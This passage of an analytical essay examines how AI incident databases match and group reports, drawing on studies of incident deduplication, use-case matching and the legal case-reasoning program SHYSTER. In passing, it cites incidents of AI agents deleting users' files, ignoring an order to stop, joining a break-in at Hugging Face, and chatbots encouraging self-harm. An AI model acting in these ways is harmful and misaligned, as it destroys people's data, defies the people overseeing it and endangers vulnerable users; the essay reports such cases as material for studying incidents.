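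A larger limitation is that every test report belonged to an incident already in the database. The test therefore included no reports for which the right answer was "none of these", and a system that only ranks incidents could not have given that answer. It is often the right answer in practice, because each of the 815 incidents must once have had a first report with nothing to match, and these make up roughly a fifth of the 3,805 reports.

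So the study measures how well software recognises a known event, which is much easier than judging a new kind of failure. In one of the paper's examples, a machine at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent. Two news reports of the accident mention Amazon, bear repellent and 54 workers, a combination that hardly any other incident could produce. A report of a new kind of failure shares no such details with the past case that might help explain it. The two may instead share a cause that neither text mentions. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that their method can overlook causes that a report doesn't spell out. They haven't yet tried it in the editors' daily work, where it could still save a lot of searching.

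### Grouping records when there is no list to match against

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) had a harder task in *RiskNet*, because most of their reports did not come with a list of incidents. They collected news, mainly in English and Chinese, and used a language model to pick out 264,776 reports of specific AI events. Then they had to work out which reports were about the same event.

Comparing every pair of reports would have taken too long, so for each report the software first retrieves the 150 others with the most similar full texts and the 150 with the most similar summaries of extracted facts, such as who was involved, which system failed and what happened. Using the summaries makes background material in an article count for less. A trained model then estimates whether each of the resulting pairs describes the same event. Part of that model works much as SHYSTER did. It checks whether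 the two reports agree on seven attributes, including the type and severity of harm, and weights each agreement, though it learns the weights from examples.

The model is not very reliable on single pairs. In a test on 244,489 pairs, it judged 14,959 to be about the same event, and about half of those judgments were right. It found 82 per cent of the pairs that were about the same event. Its overall accuracy was 96.3 per cent, but most of the pairs were about different events, so a model that always answered "different" would also have scored well.

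Because so many matches are false, merging reports through shared matches can put unrelated reports in the same cluster. When the researchers grouped reports A, B and C whenever A matched B and B matched C, more than 260,000 reports ended up in one cluster. They now add a report to a cluster only if it matches every report already there. This produced 54,386 clusters, the largest of which has 151 reports.

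Zhang and colleagues checked the result against 351 incidents for which they already knew the matching reports. The average overlap between an incident and its best-fitting cluster was 0.895, where 1 is perfect, so the strict rule evidently keeps most of the false matches from harming the result. It also splits some incidents into several clusters, and the software produced 476 clusters, about a third too many. The known incidents came from the AIID and the AIAAIC repository, another public collection of AI incidents and controversies. But two thirds of the reports in the full dataset come from a commercial collection of Chinese news, for which the error rate could be quite different.

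In *Whose Risks Count?* (November 2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues combined the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor into one list of 9,001 incidents. They first removed OECD entries that reported no actual harm or no real role for AI, and joined records that shared an AIID number or a news article. They then grouped records dated within 45 days of each other that had similar titles and summaries. To compare these texts, they used a simpler kind of cosine similarity, based on the words in each text, with rare words counting for more. Finally, a language model divided each group into separate incidents.

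The researchers told the model to keep records separate when in doubt, because "a missed merge leaves a duplicate, whereas a wrong merge erases an incident". They applied a stricter rule to records that human editors had written. Two of these could be merged only if the model compared them directly and judged that they described the same incident, and at least one of two further runs agreed without seeing the first answer.

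The published checks do not include an error rate for this grouping. The language model's close agreement with a human coder (0.92, where 1 is perfect) was on labels such as the type of harm. The number of duplicates among the 9,001 incidents is therefore unknown, though the instructions make duplicates more likely than wrong merges.

For a nearest-case search, keeping a duplicate is a better mistake than wrongly merging two incidents. A duplicate does little harm if the search returns only the nearest case. It matters more when several neighbours determine the label, because the duplicated event then counts twice. A wrong merge can remove a past case from the search altogether, and the user would have no way of noticing.

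### The same kind of harm

Allmendinger and colleagues built their list to find out whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of harm their AI later caused. For 1,901 incidents, they could compare the event with the company's filings to the US securities regulator from before and after it. They labelled both incidents and warnings with the 24 subdomains of MIT's domain taxonomy and counted a match when the labels agreed. They chose not to match by similar wording because a warning written in advance can describe only the kind of harm that might occur, not the event itself.

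For half of the 1,901 incidents, the company had not disclosed that kind of incident either beforehand or in its next filing. That share depends on how narrowly the categories are drawn. It falls to 42 per cent with MIT's seven broad domains, and to 26 per cent if a warning about any AI harm counts. Broad categories group a chatbot's wrong answer with damage to the public's access to reliable information, so a company that had warned of the first would be counted as having warned of the second.

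Even the narrower categories can be too broad. Two language models checked 94 incidents that the researchers had matched with warnings, and each classified 89 of the matches as valid, meaning that the warning described the harm. In almost half of the valid matches, though, the warning was a general sentence about the company's AI, such as Microsoft's remark that algorithms "may be flawed". One mismatch paired an incident involving poorly performing robots in a Tesla factory with warnings about Tesla's cars, both of which fell under "lack of capability or robustness".

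### The same intended use

To learn which past incidents should concern it, a company needs a different comparison, between those incidents and its own plans for AI. *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) describes a method from Trustible, which sells AI governance software. The account isn't independent, because Kornilova works for Trustible, which sponsors the AIID, and McGregor and Atherton work on the database.

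They compare intended uses because, they argue, searching by the name of the product or its maker works badly. A widely used model has incidents from many unrelated applications, most of them irrelevant to any one customer. A company searching by name would also miss incidents in which a different model failed at the same job.

Incident reports describe what went wrong but seldom what the system was for. Companies' own documents describe the purpose, but among details of data handling and internal reviews. Annotators using the GMF taxonomy recorded each system's goal by hand, and the AIID's "risk checklists" let users search by those goals. But annotators had labelled only 188 incidents by 2024, according to Paeth and colleagues, and Kornilova and colleagues call the labelling slow and speculative.

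Trustible uses a language model to write a plausible statement of purpose for each incident, of the kind someone might have written before the system went into use. The model also cuts a company's description of its own system down to the intended use. The software then compares the embeddings of these summaries. In Kornilova and colleagues' example, a company that uses a tool to suggest code to its programmers would see an incident in which a different code-completion tool produced unlicensed code.

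A search by intended use can return very different results from a search for the same event or the same kind of harm. Starting from the loss of Baude's lecture notes, a search for the same event would find another news article about Baude, and a search for the same kind of harm could find the attempted deletion of Yue's emails. A search by intended use, such as "an assistant that edits teaching materials", might instead return a case in which an assistant inserted false information into a course reader without deleting anything. A university that uses AI to edit its courses would want to know about both that case and Baude's. But the search might not return Yue's case, because managing an inbox is a different use, even though an agent with access to the university's files could delete them in much the same way.

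According to *Trustible Leads Inaugural Sponsor Cohort for the AI Incident Database* (2026), customers can link their inventories of AI systems to relevant incidents and receive alerts about new ones. Kornilova and colleagues see these matches as a continuous source of information for risk assessment, so that a company can act before a known harm happens again. They don't say what a company should do about a particular match, and the method does not carry over a severity rating or a verdict from the old incident. Someone at the company still has to find out how the earlier system failed, whether the company's own system could fail the same way, and what safeguards are already in place.

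They give no figures for how often the matches are relevant. They warn that the language model may get a system's purpose wrong, and that the lack of a match is not evidence of safety, because the database mostly covers events that journalists or researchers noticed.

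## Whether the similarity weights can be specified

Any measure of similarity depends on the weight given to each difference. In Popple's copyright example, the prediction for *Jain*, the dispute over unlicensed music in a tavern, depends on the weights of two questions.

Three of the ten past cases have no unknown answers and differ from *Jain* on exactly one. Incitement by the accused helped to cause the infringement in *Bradford* and *Mellor*, but not in *Jain*. The accused had reason to expect the infringement in *Jain*, but not in *Ciryl*, another case about a band. The table gives the distance from *Jain* under three sets of weights.

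| Past case | Result | Differs on | Equal weights | SHYSTER's weights | Weights equal to the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bradford* | Authorized | Incitement | 1 | 4.17 | 0.24 |
| *Mellor* | Authorized | Incitement | 1 | 4.17 | 0.24 |
| *Ciryl* | Not authorized | Knowledge | 1 | 11.11 | 0.09 |

With equal weights, the three cases tie. SHYSTER uses FINDER's formula, which gives more weight to questions whose answers rarely vary. This makes *Bradford* and *Mellor* much nearer than *Ciryl*, so the program predicted "authorized". The Federal Court of Australia reached the same result. The last column uses the usual weighting in statistical classification, which gives more weight to questions whose answers vary more. With those weights, *Ciryl* is nearest and the prediction is wrong.

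A majority vote would also break the tie correctly, because two of the three cases have the result "authorized". So would SHYSTER's own rule for ties, which gives priority to higher courts, because the Privy Council decided *Mellor* and the English Court of Appeal decided *Ciryl*. But neither method settles whether knowledge matters more than incitement, the question a lawyer would want to argue about.

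SHYSTER's weights can also lead it to a wrong prediction. In *Hodgens v Gunn*, a dispute over the right to a fair hearing, the program predicted that the law implied no such right, but the court held that it did. Without weights, the nearest cases would have been two that supported the court's answer. Popple writes that SHYSTER's weights did better overall in his trials than equal weights or weights based on the variance, but he gives no figures.

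### Where weights come from

The obvious source for the weights is an expert. But Popple quotes Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland, two researchers in AI and law, who found that lawyers may call one attribute more important than another but almost never put a figure on it. The developers of LESTER, another legal program, chose weights to match the importance they thought an expert would attach to each feature, then adjusted them by trial and error. However, a developer who adjusts the weights until the program gets its cases right can no longer use those cases to test it.

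Mackaay and Robillard avoided the problem in their work on Canadian tax decisions by counting every difference equally. They thought this more reliable than setting weights by multiple regression, a statistical method for estimating how much each attribute contributes to the result. Their predictions compared well with those of an earlier study of the same cases.

Equal weights still involve a choice, though. Popple, citing the statistician Everitt, notes that any attribute left off the list in effect has a weight of zero. An expert who splits one question into two also doubles its influence. Mackaay and Robillard removed past cases whose results disagreed with those of most of their neighbours, because the decisions seemed wrong. But a case can also disagree with its neighbours because the weights are wrong, and removing it hides evidence of that error.

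SHYSTER's formula requires no numbers from an expert, but it ignores the results of the cases and uses only the share of past cases in which the answer to a question is "yes". Knowledge has a weight of 11.11 because the answer is "no" in only one of the ten cases, *Ciryl* itself. The question about reasonable steps has the same answer in all ten cases, so its weight is infinite.

The formula would give an irrelevant question the same weight. In *Miles*, the band played "I've Got a Lovely Bunch of Coconuts". If Popple had asked whether the song was about fruit, and *Miles* was the only "yes", that question would also have had a weight of 11.11. Popple relies on Tyree's argument that experts have a special reason when they list a question whose answer hardly varies. That argument is reasonable for seven questions about one point of law, but much weaker for the labels in an incident database,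 which serve many purposes and may be rare only because annotators seldom thought of them.

The remaining option is to learn the weights from results. *A Review and Empirical Evaluation of Feature Weighting Methods*, a 1990s survey by Wettschereck, Aha and Mohri, describes a simple rule that Salzberg used in 1991. After each prediction, the program compares the new case with the past case it relied on. If the prediction was right, it raises the weights of the attributes on which the two cases agree and lowers the others. If the prediction was wrong, it does the reverse. Suppose the program starts with equal weights and uses the result of *Ciryl* as its prediction for *Jain*. The prediction is wrong, so the program raises the weight of knowledge, the one attribute on which the cases differ, and lowers the other six. *Ciryl* is then further away from the next case that resembles *Jain*.

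Wettschereck and colleagues found in their experiments that methods using this kind of feedback handled interacting attributes better than methods without it, and generally needed less data.

They still need a lot of data, because each result narrows the possible weights only slightly. From *Jain*, the program can learn only that knowledge should count for more than incitement. A wide range of weights would fit ten such results equally well and may give different answers in an eleventh case. Popple points out that courts have usually decided too few cases in any one area for a program to learn from them. The decided cases are also unrepresentative, since people seldom litigate when the answer is clear.

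The results must also be trustworthy. If someone had recorded *Jain* as "not authorized", the same rule would have lowered the weight of knowledge. A program that learns only from results also discards other information in the judgment. In a paper on case-based reasoning, Ashley and Rissland observe that a judge decides a case because of some facts and in spite of others, and so in effect weights them.

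The AI incident databases hold thousands of records, enough for some kinds of learning. A person can usually check whether two reports describe the same event, and Zhang and colleagues could learn weights for that task from examples. Severity is harder because MIT's two reviewers often rated it differently, so a program trained on one reviewer's ratings might learn weights that the other would reject. If a language model had supplied the ratings, the program would learn the similarity weights implied by the language model's ratings, whether or not they were sensible.

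### Ashley's objections to numerical weights

Ashley (1988), in *Modelling Legal Argument*, described HYPO, a program that argues both sides of a dispute from past cases. HYPO has no numerical weights. Popple's thesis lists five reasons Ashley gave for omitting them and responds to three of them.

Ashley's premise is that lawyers don't reason with weights and rarely agree to supply any. Popple accepts this but replies that SHYSTER doesn't require them to.

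Ashley also argues that no authority justifies any particular set of weights. Lawyers would disagree about the numbers and couldn't cite them to a court. Popple replies that a set of weights can still be useful, even though this disagreement prevents it from being definitive. The weights never appear in SHYSTER's arguments, so he thinks it doesn't matter how well they reflect legal reasoning.

Another complaint is that a single number destroys the information lawyers need to compare two cases. Popple answers that SHYSTER uses the numbers only to choose which cases to discuss. Its report then sets out their similarities and differences in words.

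These are good replies for a program that finds cases for a lawyer to argue about. But SHYSTER also predicts results, and in *Jain* the prediction depended on the weights. It was also worse at choosing cases than at predicting results. It predicted the right result in about 95 per cent of Popple's tests with real and invented cases, but in two of the four areas of law he rated only about 40 per cent of its chosen cases as good. He thought his standard was a little harsh, since it could count against a case that neither the judge nor the lawyers had cited.

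Popple concedes Ashley's point that an attribute's weight depends on its context. A lawyer may think that one factor generally matters more than another and still know of cases where it matters less. Popple also concedes that fixing the weights too early can lead a lawyer to overlook a factor that seldom matters but is crucial in the case at hand.

For these reasons, Ashley and Rissland (1988), in *Waiting on Weighting*, propose putting off weights for as long as possible and comparing the competing factors without numbers. Popple thought SHYSTER's descriptions of cases were too simple for that. He kept the weights because some attributes clearly matter more than others in law. But he also repeated a warning by Kenneth Lambert and Mark Grunewald about "the necessary arbitrariness of any weighting function".

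### An attribute that matters only sometimes

Better numbers would not solve the problem of context. Suppose that AI agents sometimes mishandle a company's files, either by deleting them or by emailing them to a stranger. A deletion is serious if there was no backup. For an email a backup is irrelevant, and the incident is serious if the files were confidential. The company has four past cases on record:

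| Past case | What the agent did | Was there a backup? | Were the files confidential? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deleted the files | Yes | Yes | Minor |
| 2 | Deleted the files | No | No | Serious |
| 3 | Emailed the files | Yes | Yes | Serious |
| 4 | Emailed the files | No | No | Minor |

Now an agent deletes confidential files that had no backup. This is serious, so case 2 should be nearer than case 1. Case 2 differs from the new case only in confidentiality, and case 1 differs only in whether there was a backup, so the backup must have the larger weight.

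Next, an agent emails confidential files that had no backup. This is also serious, so case 3 should be nearer than case 4. Case 3 differs from the new case only on the backup and case 4 only on confidentiality, so this time confidentiality must have the larger weight. No single set of weights can meet both requirements. Changing the weight for what the agent did doesn't help, because each new case involves the same action as the two past cases it is compared with.

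An analyst could fix this example by adding a combined question, "Did the agent delete files that had no backup?", but would have to foresee the need for it. The analyst could also use one set of weights for deletions and another for emails. Wettschereck and colleagues mention methods of this kind, and also methods that give weights to pairs of attributes. Both kinds of method need more data because they have more weights. Seven attributes have seven weights, for example, and adding one for every pair brings the total to 28.

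Popple had the same problem with copyright. If the accused took reasonable steps to prevent the infringement, they did not authorize it, whatever the answers to the other questions. He suggested that future versions of SHYSTER might use conditional attributes to express rules like this.

### Counting the same fact twice

Adding questions also makes it more likely that two of them cover the same thing. If an expert unwittingly asks one question in two forms, every difference on it counts double. SHYSTER therefore checks every pair of questions and warns the expert about any pair whose answers are always the same or always opposite across the past cases.

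It also looks for weaker links. Suppose that both answers are known in N cases, with x "yes" answers to the first question, y to the second, and n cases with a "yes" to both. If the two questions were unrelated, the probability of exactly n such cases would be

P(n) = C(x, n) × C(N − x, y − n) / C(N, y)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The program adds up the probabilities of all counts at least as high as the actual one, and separately of all counts at least as low. If either total is below 0.05, it warns the expert. This is Fisher's exact test, which, unlike the more common chi-squared test, works with small samples.

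Popple's example has 13 cases, with six "yes" answers to one question and seven to the other. If five cases have a "yes" to both, the probability of a count that high or higher is 0.0775, so SHYSTER issues no warning. If six do, the probability is 0.0041, and SHYSTER issues a warning. The expert then decides what to do, because two questions can have the same answers in every past case and still differ in the next.

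The test can miss an obvious link with so few cases. The copyright list includes one question about whether the infringer was an employee of the accused and another about whether the infringer was an independent contractor. Nobody can be both in the same job. Nine of the ten cases have known answers to both questions: one involves an employee, three involve contractors and none involves both. But this pattern would appear two times in three even if the answers were unrelated, so the test does not detect the link.

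The overlap has a large effect on the distances. *Miles*, where the musicians were employees, is 18.79 from *Jain*, where the infringer was a contractor. The difference between employee and contractor counts under both questions and accounts for 14.62 of that distance.

Incident databases have the opposite problem. With thousands of records, the test would pick up even slight links between labels, and many labels overlap to some degree. A search that combined CSET's labels with MIT's would count the type of harm at least twice. Someone would have to decide how much to correct for this double counting, which again means choosing weights.

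### The weights inside an embedding

An embedding also weights the features of a text, but nobody has stated the weights. In the earlier robotaxi example, the third number contributed half of the similarity to the fire engine incident, and nothing indicates what it stands for. A researcher can delete a detail from a report and measure how much the similarity score changes, but the same detail may count for more or less in another report.

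Recent theoretical work suggests that a document's topics strongly influence its embedding. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) starts from a topic model, which treats every document as a mixture of topics. Under that model, each topic has a central point among the embeddings, and a document's embedding is a weighted average of those points, even though the embedding model was trained without topic labels.

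If incident reports fit this description, two reports will be close when they cover the same topics in similar proportions. The cause of a failure will affect the score only as far as it changes the topics. An article about Baude's lecture notes is largely about a university, and one about Yue's emails is largely about a technology company, so the two could be far apart even if the same fault caused both incidents. But the derivation depends on the topic model, and standard topic models ignore word order. Real embedding models use word order, so they may pick up more about who did what to whom.

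Different embedding models also give slightly different similarity scores. *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) measured the similarity of news articles within each of 9,267 topics. Two ways of embedding the same articles gave average scores of 0.833 and 0.820. The gap was 0.02 to 0.03 for topics with moderate similarity and disappeared for those with the highest similarity.

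That hardly matters for an average over thousands of topics, but it could matter in a search for a single nearest case if the two best candidates are only 0.01 apart. Because the gap isn't constant, two models might well rank those candidates differently, and the new incident would then get a different label.

Further training can change which texts an embedding model rates as similar, but the change depends on the training examples. Russo and colleagues trained their models to match reports with the incidents they describe. Names and places are good clues for that task, so the training probably gave them more weight. To give causes more weight, someone would need many pairs of incidents with the same known cause, and outsiders seldom learn the cause. Russo and colleagues used only the text of the reports, but they suggest adding the database's categories and tags in future, and using large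 language models to look for causal links.

Some newer embedding models also accept an instruction with the text, such as to compare incidents by cause. This lets users specify what should count, though not how much. Russo and colleagues did not test such instructions. A good test would check whether the instruction moves incidents that share a cause but not a topic ahead of those that share a topic but not a cause.

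A more reliable way to control the weights is to change the text before computing the embedding. Kornilova and colleagues do this when they compare only short statements of what each system was for. If a statement omits the company's name, the name doesn't affect the score. A summary of the cause would work the same way, but only for the minority of incidents whose cause is known.

### Which judgments can tolerate rough weights

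Rough weights do the least harm in a search that a person will check. An editor who wants to know whether an event is already in the database can read the top ten results, and it makes little difference whether the right one is first or sixth. Rough weights are riskier for a company looking for past failures that might affect its own systems, because it can't see what the search missed. It can at least run several searches, such as one by intended use and one by type of harm, and read the results of each.

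Copying a severity rating is riskier. The rating comes from a single past case, so a small change in the weights can select a different case with a very different rating. To guard against this, users can vary the weights and see whether the answer changes, as SHYSTER's users could do with a built-in tool. In *Jain*, the weight of knowledge could fall by more than 60 per cent, from 11.11 to just above 4.17, before the prediction changed. In a case like that, it is enough to agree that knowledge matters more than incitement, which a lawyer might well accept without naming a number. If an incident's severity rating changes across reasonable sets of weights, someone should rate the incident directly.

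Weights are the wrong tool for deciding whether a company has a legal duty to report an incident, because the search will return a nearest case however heavily the deciding attribute is weighted. If every past case involved a system that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk and the new case did not, the search would still return one of them.

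## Whether the relevant features can be known in advance

Weights can only adjust the influence of attributes that somebody has thought to list. An attribute missing from SHYSTER's list adds nothing to the distance between two cases, however important it is. If two cases differ only in that attribute, the program puts them at distance zero and treats them as identical, whatever weights the listed attributes have.

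Popple used seven questions to describe 15 leading cases on the right to a fair hearing. His program SHYSTER warned him that three pairs of cases had the same answers but opposite results. He reasoned that either a court had wrongly decided one case in each pair or the list lacked a question. He thought the courts had decided all of the cases correctly, but he added no question because his seven covered the factors that a legal scholar had identified as important. When such a pair was nearest to a new case, SHYSTER issued a warning and followed the more important decision.

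Incident searches have the same problem. Mengesha and colleagues asked how many conversations a year involve a chatbot encouraging suicide or self-harm, or failing to discourage it, when an American user seeks support. For 2025, their language model found 12 AIID incidents that fully matched. Six were about individual people, three were reports of safety tests in which chatbots had given such answers, and three were composite accounts covering many users. The model treated a suicide and a safety test as equally good matches. That may be tolerable in a count, but copying a severity rating from one to the other would be a serious mistake.

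### Who finds the relevant facts

Karl Branting, a computer scientist who built a legal reasoning program called GREBE around 1990, objected that finding the relevant aspects of a new case is often the hardest step. A program with a fixed list of features leaves that step to the user.

Anne Gardner, another researcher in AI and law, had collected a similar complaint from several writers. Popple replied that anyone who works with case law has to choose which facts to include, and that knowing how to choose them is part of a legal expert's skill. There is some evidence that experts can do it well. Two of the lawyers who helped him describe areas of law for SHYSTER said the exercise had changed how they saw their own fields. One found the law on who counts as an employee more systematic than she had thought.

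But this reply relies on an expert who draws up the list from decided cases and has not seen the new one. If a dispute depends on something that no judge has yet considered, the expert had no reason to list it, and the user, who does see the new facts, is not asked about it. SHYSTER did let users add an attribute of their own, but they had to supply its weight, and lawyers almost never offer such numbers.

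Which features are relevant also depends on the purpose of the list. Popple wanted experts to include anything that had influenced results, even if it shouldn't have. If a person's skin colour had proved relevant in the leading cases, it belonged on the list, because SHYSTER was meant to predict what courts would do. Someone comparing cases to ensure fairness would leave it off. A list for predicting which AI incidents lead to an official investigation might well include how famous the company is, but a list for rating severity should not.

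### Why counting shared properties does not help

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) that we can't avoid choosing features by counting everything two cases have in common. In his example of luggage at an airport, a spectator may notice the shape and colour of the suitcases, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers about who owns them and where they are going. Which suitcases are most alike depends on who is comparing them and why.

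Goodman also pointed out that if every possible grouping of things counts as a property, any two things share as many properties as any other two. Satosi Watanabe proved a similar result for yes-or-no descriptions in *Knowing and Guessing* (1969). It is called the ugly duckling theorem, because by this count an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

Two attributes are enough to see how it works. Suppose that we ask of every incident whether an AI agent deleted files and whether it ignored an order to stop. There are four possible kinds of incident:

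- A: it deleted files and ignored an order.
- B: it deleted files but ignored no order.
- C: it ignored an order but deleted no files.
- D: it did neither.

A predicate is any description that is true of some of these kinds and false of the rest, including descriptions true of all four or of none. A predicate can be true or false of each kind, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 predicates. Those true of both A and B can still be true or false of C and of D, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 of them. Every other pair also shares four predicates.

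| Predicates true of A and B | Predicates true of B and C |
|---|---|
| It deleted files | It did exactly one of the two things |
| It did at least one of the two things | It did at least one of the two things |
| It deleted files or did neither thing | It did at most one of the two things |
| Any incident at all | Any incident at all |

The loss of William Baude's lecture notes is an incident of kind B, and the attempt on Summer Yue's emails is close to kind A. These two incidents share no more predicates than Baude's loss shares with an incident of kind C, in which a robot keeps moving after someone tells it to stop. Yet most people would say that Baude's loss is more like the attempt on Yue's emails.

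The property "did exactly one of the two things" is artificial and nobody would care about it, but the reason for ignoring it has to come from outside the count. Goodman considered counting only the important properties, and replied that importance changes with context and interest. The theorem does not make every choice of features equally good. A lawyer can have excellent reasons to ask whether someone knew about an infringement rather than whether the song was about fruit, but she gets those reasons from the law rather than from a measure of similarity.

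Listing every feature that might matter doesn't work either. Seven yes-or-no questions allow 128 combinations of answers, and 20 allow more than a million, so as questions are added, a modest collection of cases soon contains nothing close to a new one. Irrelevant questions can also outweigh the relevant ones. If we added 40 questions whose answers were coin tosses, two incidents that agreed on all seven relevant questions would still differ on about 20 of the others. With equal weights, the relevant questions could produce a difference of at most seven.

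### A question whose answer had never varied

SHYSTER's question about reasonable steps is the best example of an expert listing a feature before it was needed. Because the answer was "no" in all ten copyright cases, no statistical analysis of them could have suggested the question. Testing would not have shown that it was missing, either. When Popple changed the answer to "unknown" in his test cases, SHYSTER reached the same conclusions from the same past cases.

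The question about reasonable steps matters only when the answer in a new case is "yes". If the tavern owner in *Jain* had taken reasonable steps, then without the question *Bradford* would still be 4.17 away and the prediction would be "authorized". Including it would put every past case infinitely far away, because the question has infinite weight. As a safeguard, SHYSTER then uses hypothetical cases, which the expert can write for each result with the ideal combination of answers. The one for "not authorized" includes reasonable steps and is 20.37 away, so the program, as Popple described it in 1992, would base its opinion on that case. That would be correct, because someone who takes reasonable steps does not authorize an infringement.

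The expert therefore had to foresee both that the question would matter and how it should be answered. He could do so because judges had explained their thinking about the question in cases whose outcomes did not depend on it. News reports of AI incidents seldom contain such reasoning. A reporter may mention that deleted data had no backup, but has little reason to discuss what would have happened if the agent had first asked for permission.

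This fix also stops working once a court decides such a case. Suppose a court clears the careful tavern owner, and the expert adds the decision to the other ten. One case in 11 now has a "yes" for reasonable steps, so under SHYSTER's formula the weight falls from infinity to 12.10. The next dispute involves a company that installs juke-boxes and also took reasonable steps. It differs from the tavern owner's case on three questions, with weights that add up to 12.52. It differs from the old juke-box case, in which the installer had authorized the infringement, only on reasonable steps, a distance of 12.10. The old juke-box case is therefore nearest, so SHYSTER predicts "authorized" and does worse than it did before the right precedent was added.

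### From poison to motor cars

Courts, too, have had to change their view of which features matter. Edward Levi, in *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1949), traces a century of cases about people injured by badly made products. The usual rule was that a careless maker was liable only to the buyer. In 1842 an English court applied this rule against a coachman injured by a defective mail coach, because the supplier's contract was with the Postmaster General, not the coachman. Courts made an exception for things dangerous by nature, such as poison.

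In *MacPherson v Buick* (1916), a car's defective wooden wheel collapsed, throwing out the owner, who had bought the car from a dealer. The table sets out the main New York precedents. The answers in the fourth column follow Judge Benjamin Cardozo's reading of them in his opinion for the state's highest court.

| Case | Product | Dangerous by nature? | Would others use it without testing it? | Maker liable? |
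|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Thomas v Winchester* (1852) | Mislabelled poison | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Loop v Litchfield* (1870) | Wheel for a circular saw | No | No, the buyer knew of the flaw | No |
| *Losee v Clute* (1873) | Steam boiler | No | No, the buyer tested it | No |
| *Devlin v Smith* (1882) | Scaffold | No | Yes | Yes |
| *Statler v Ray* (1909) | Coffee urn | No | Yes | Yes |
| *MacPherson v Buick* (1916) | Car | No | Yes | Yes |

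In 1875 a list with only the question about dangerous things would have worked perfectly. Then the court held the builder of a scaffold liable, and later the maker of an urn. Four cases now had the same answer to that question, but the defendant was liable in only two of them, and a car would have been at distance zero from all four. Cardozo put the car with the scaffold and the urn by extending liability to anything that would endanger life if carelessly made, provided that the maker knew that people other than the buyer would use it without new tests.

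The court that decided the boiler case in 1873 already knew that the buyer had tested the boiler, but this fact looked decisive only after later cases. Levi concludes that legal categories change as courts apply them.

In 1915 a federal appeals court had ruled for Cadillac in a very similar case about a broken car wheel. A nearest-case program would probably have selected that decision, but Cardozo, who was not bound by it, declined to follow it. The dissenting judge in *MacPherson* thought a car moving at eight miles an hour was no more dangerous than a carriage at the same speed. The federal court adopted Cardozo's view in 1919.

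### Taxonomies that had to grow

Lists for AI incidents have changed much faster. When Mylius described his classification tool in April 2025, it had already labelled the full AIID using MIT's domain taxonomy, which then had 23 subdomains. MIT added another in 2025 for risks from interacting AI agents, such as conflict, collusion and failures that spread from one system to the next. Records labelled under the earlier version could not have received that label.

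One record this affects describes the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes as trading programs reacted to one another. Under the old list, a labeller would have had to choose something like "lack of capability or robustness", the subdomain that also covers poorly performing factory robots. A search by subdomain would then have grouped the crash with those robot failures as the same kind of event.

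The new subdomain is also an example of foresight. MIT compiles its taxonomy from published work on risks, so the addition probably reflects researchers' warnings more than past incidents. MIT added it before July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But a single label for interacting agents covers both agents that plan an attack together and trading programs that merely respond to the same prices, so anyone who needs to tell them apart will have to add another question.

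The severity scale also covers more types of harm now: 13, up from ten in April 2025, when they ranged from physical injury to loss of privacy. Incidents rated on the earlier scale have no rating for the three added types. Filling those gaps with "negligible" would make old incidents look alike on points that nobody had examined.

### Declining to answer

One safeguard is to set a maximum distance and give no answer when even the nearest case is farther away than that. Mengesha and colleagues do something similar when they estimate trends. If the plausible range for a harm spans more than a factor of 100, or experts can't agree on a range, the analyst abstains and labels the question "unclassifiable". They call this "principled abstention" and treat it as a valid finding.

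SHYSTER had no such limit and could rank even infinite distances, first by the number of infinite weights and then by the remaining weights. One of Popple's tests was *Salemi v MacKellar*. Salemi was an Italian who had overstayed his permit in Australia and applied under an amnesty that the immigration minister had announced. One question was whether the authorities had suggested they would grant a new benefit. The answer was "yes" for Salemi but "no" in every past case where it was known. SHYSTER still named a nearest case and predicted that Salemi had a right to a hearing. The High Court ruled against him, although Popple's legal expert said lawyers now generally think the court was wrong. A program that abstained would at least have alerted a lawyer to the lack of precedent on that point.

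A maximum distance works only if the new feature is on the list. If the list leaves out the question about reasonable steps, the real *Jain* and our version with a careful tavern owner are both 4.17 from *Bradford*, so we can't set a limit that accepts one and rejects the other.

It would be better to abstain when equally near cases have different results, since that is a sign of a missing feature. In the product cases, this rule would have taken effect after the scaffold decision of 1882, 34 years before *MacPherson*. But it needs at least one surprising result on record, so it would not have helped in the scaffold case itself, and the first failure of any new kind would still be judged like the older cases.

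### Adding the feature afterwards

Once someone has noticed a missing feature, they can add it to the list and relabel the old records. Under Popple's approach, if judges first recognised a factor in a recent case, the expert also assessed the earlier cases for it, as though it had always been important. Popple expected some changes in the law to require new attributes or even a complete rewrite of the list.

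Language models make relabelling much less work. One of Mylius's two main reasons for building his tool was to apply new or updated taxonomies to old data. The tool records a short justification for every classification and a confidence rating for each incident, so people can check doubtful labels first. In his spot checks, the tool's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for about a fifth of incidents. Newer models may well do better, and a person could review the incidents that matter most.

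But a better model can't recover facts that the original reports left out. A journalist who wrote about a trading failure ten years ago had little reason to ask whether the programs involved had exchanged messages. The answer for that case should then be recorded as "unknown", and if most old records have that label, the new question is little help in finding the nearest case. Entering "no" instead, as FINDER did with unknown answers, would make a new incident in which agents had exchanged messages seem unlike every old one, even if the agents in some of those had done the same.

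Revision also begins only after the old list has misjudged a case, unless someone foresees the need for it. This may be acceptable for a search tool, since the editors who use it can correct the mistake. It is more serious if a regulator has relied on the result to decide whether a dangerous system can stay in use.

### Letting a language model propose features

A language model can also read the full reports and suggest features that no one has listed. This answers much of Branting's objection, because the model does some of the search for relevant features that SHYSTER left to the user. For Baude's lecture notes, it might suggest recording whether the instruction was ambiguous and whether Claude asked for confirmation before deleting anything. It could then check every record in the AIID for the same features, which would take human annotators months.

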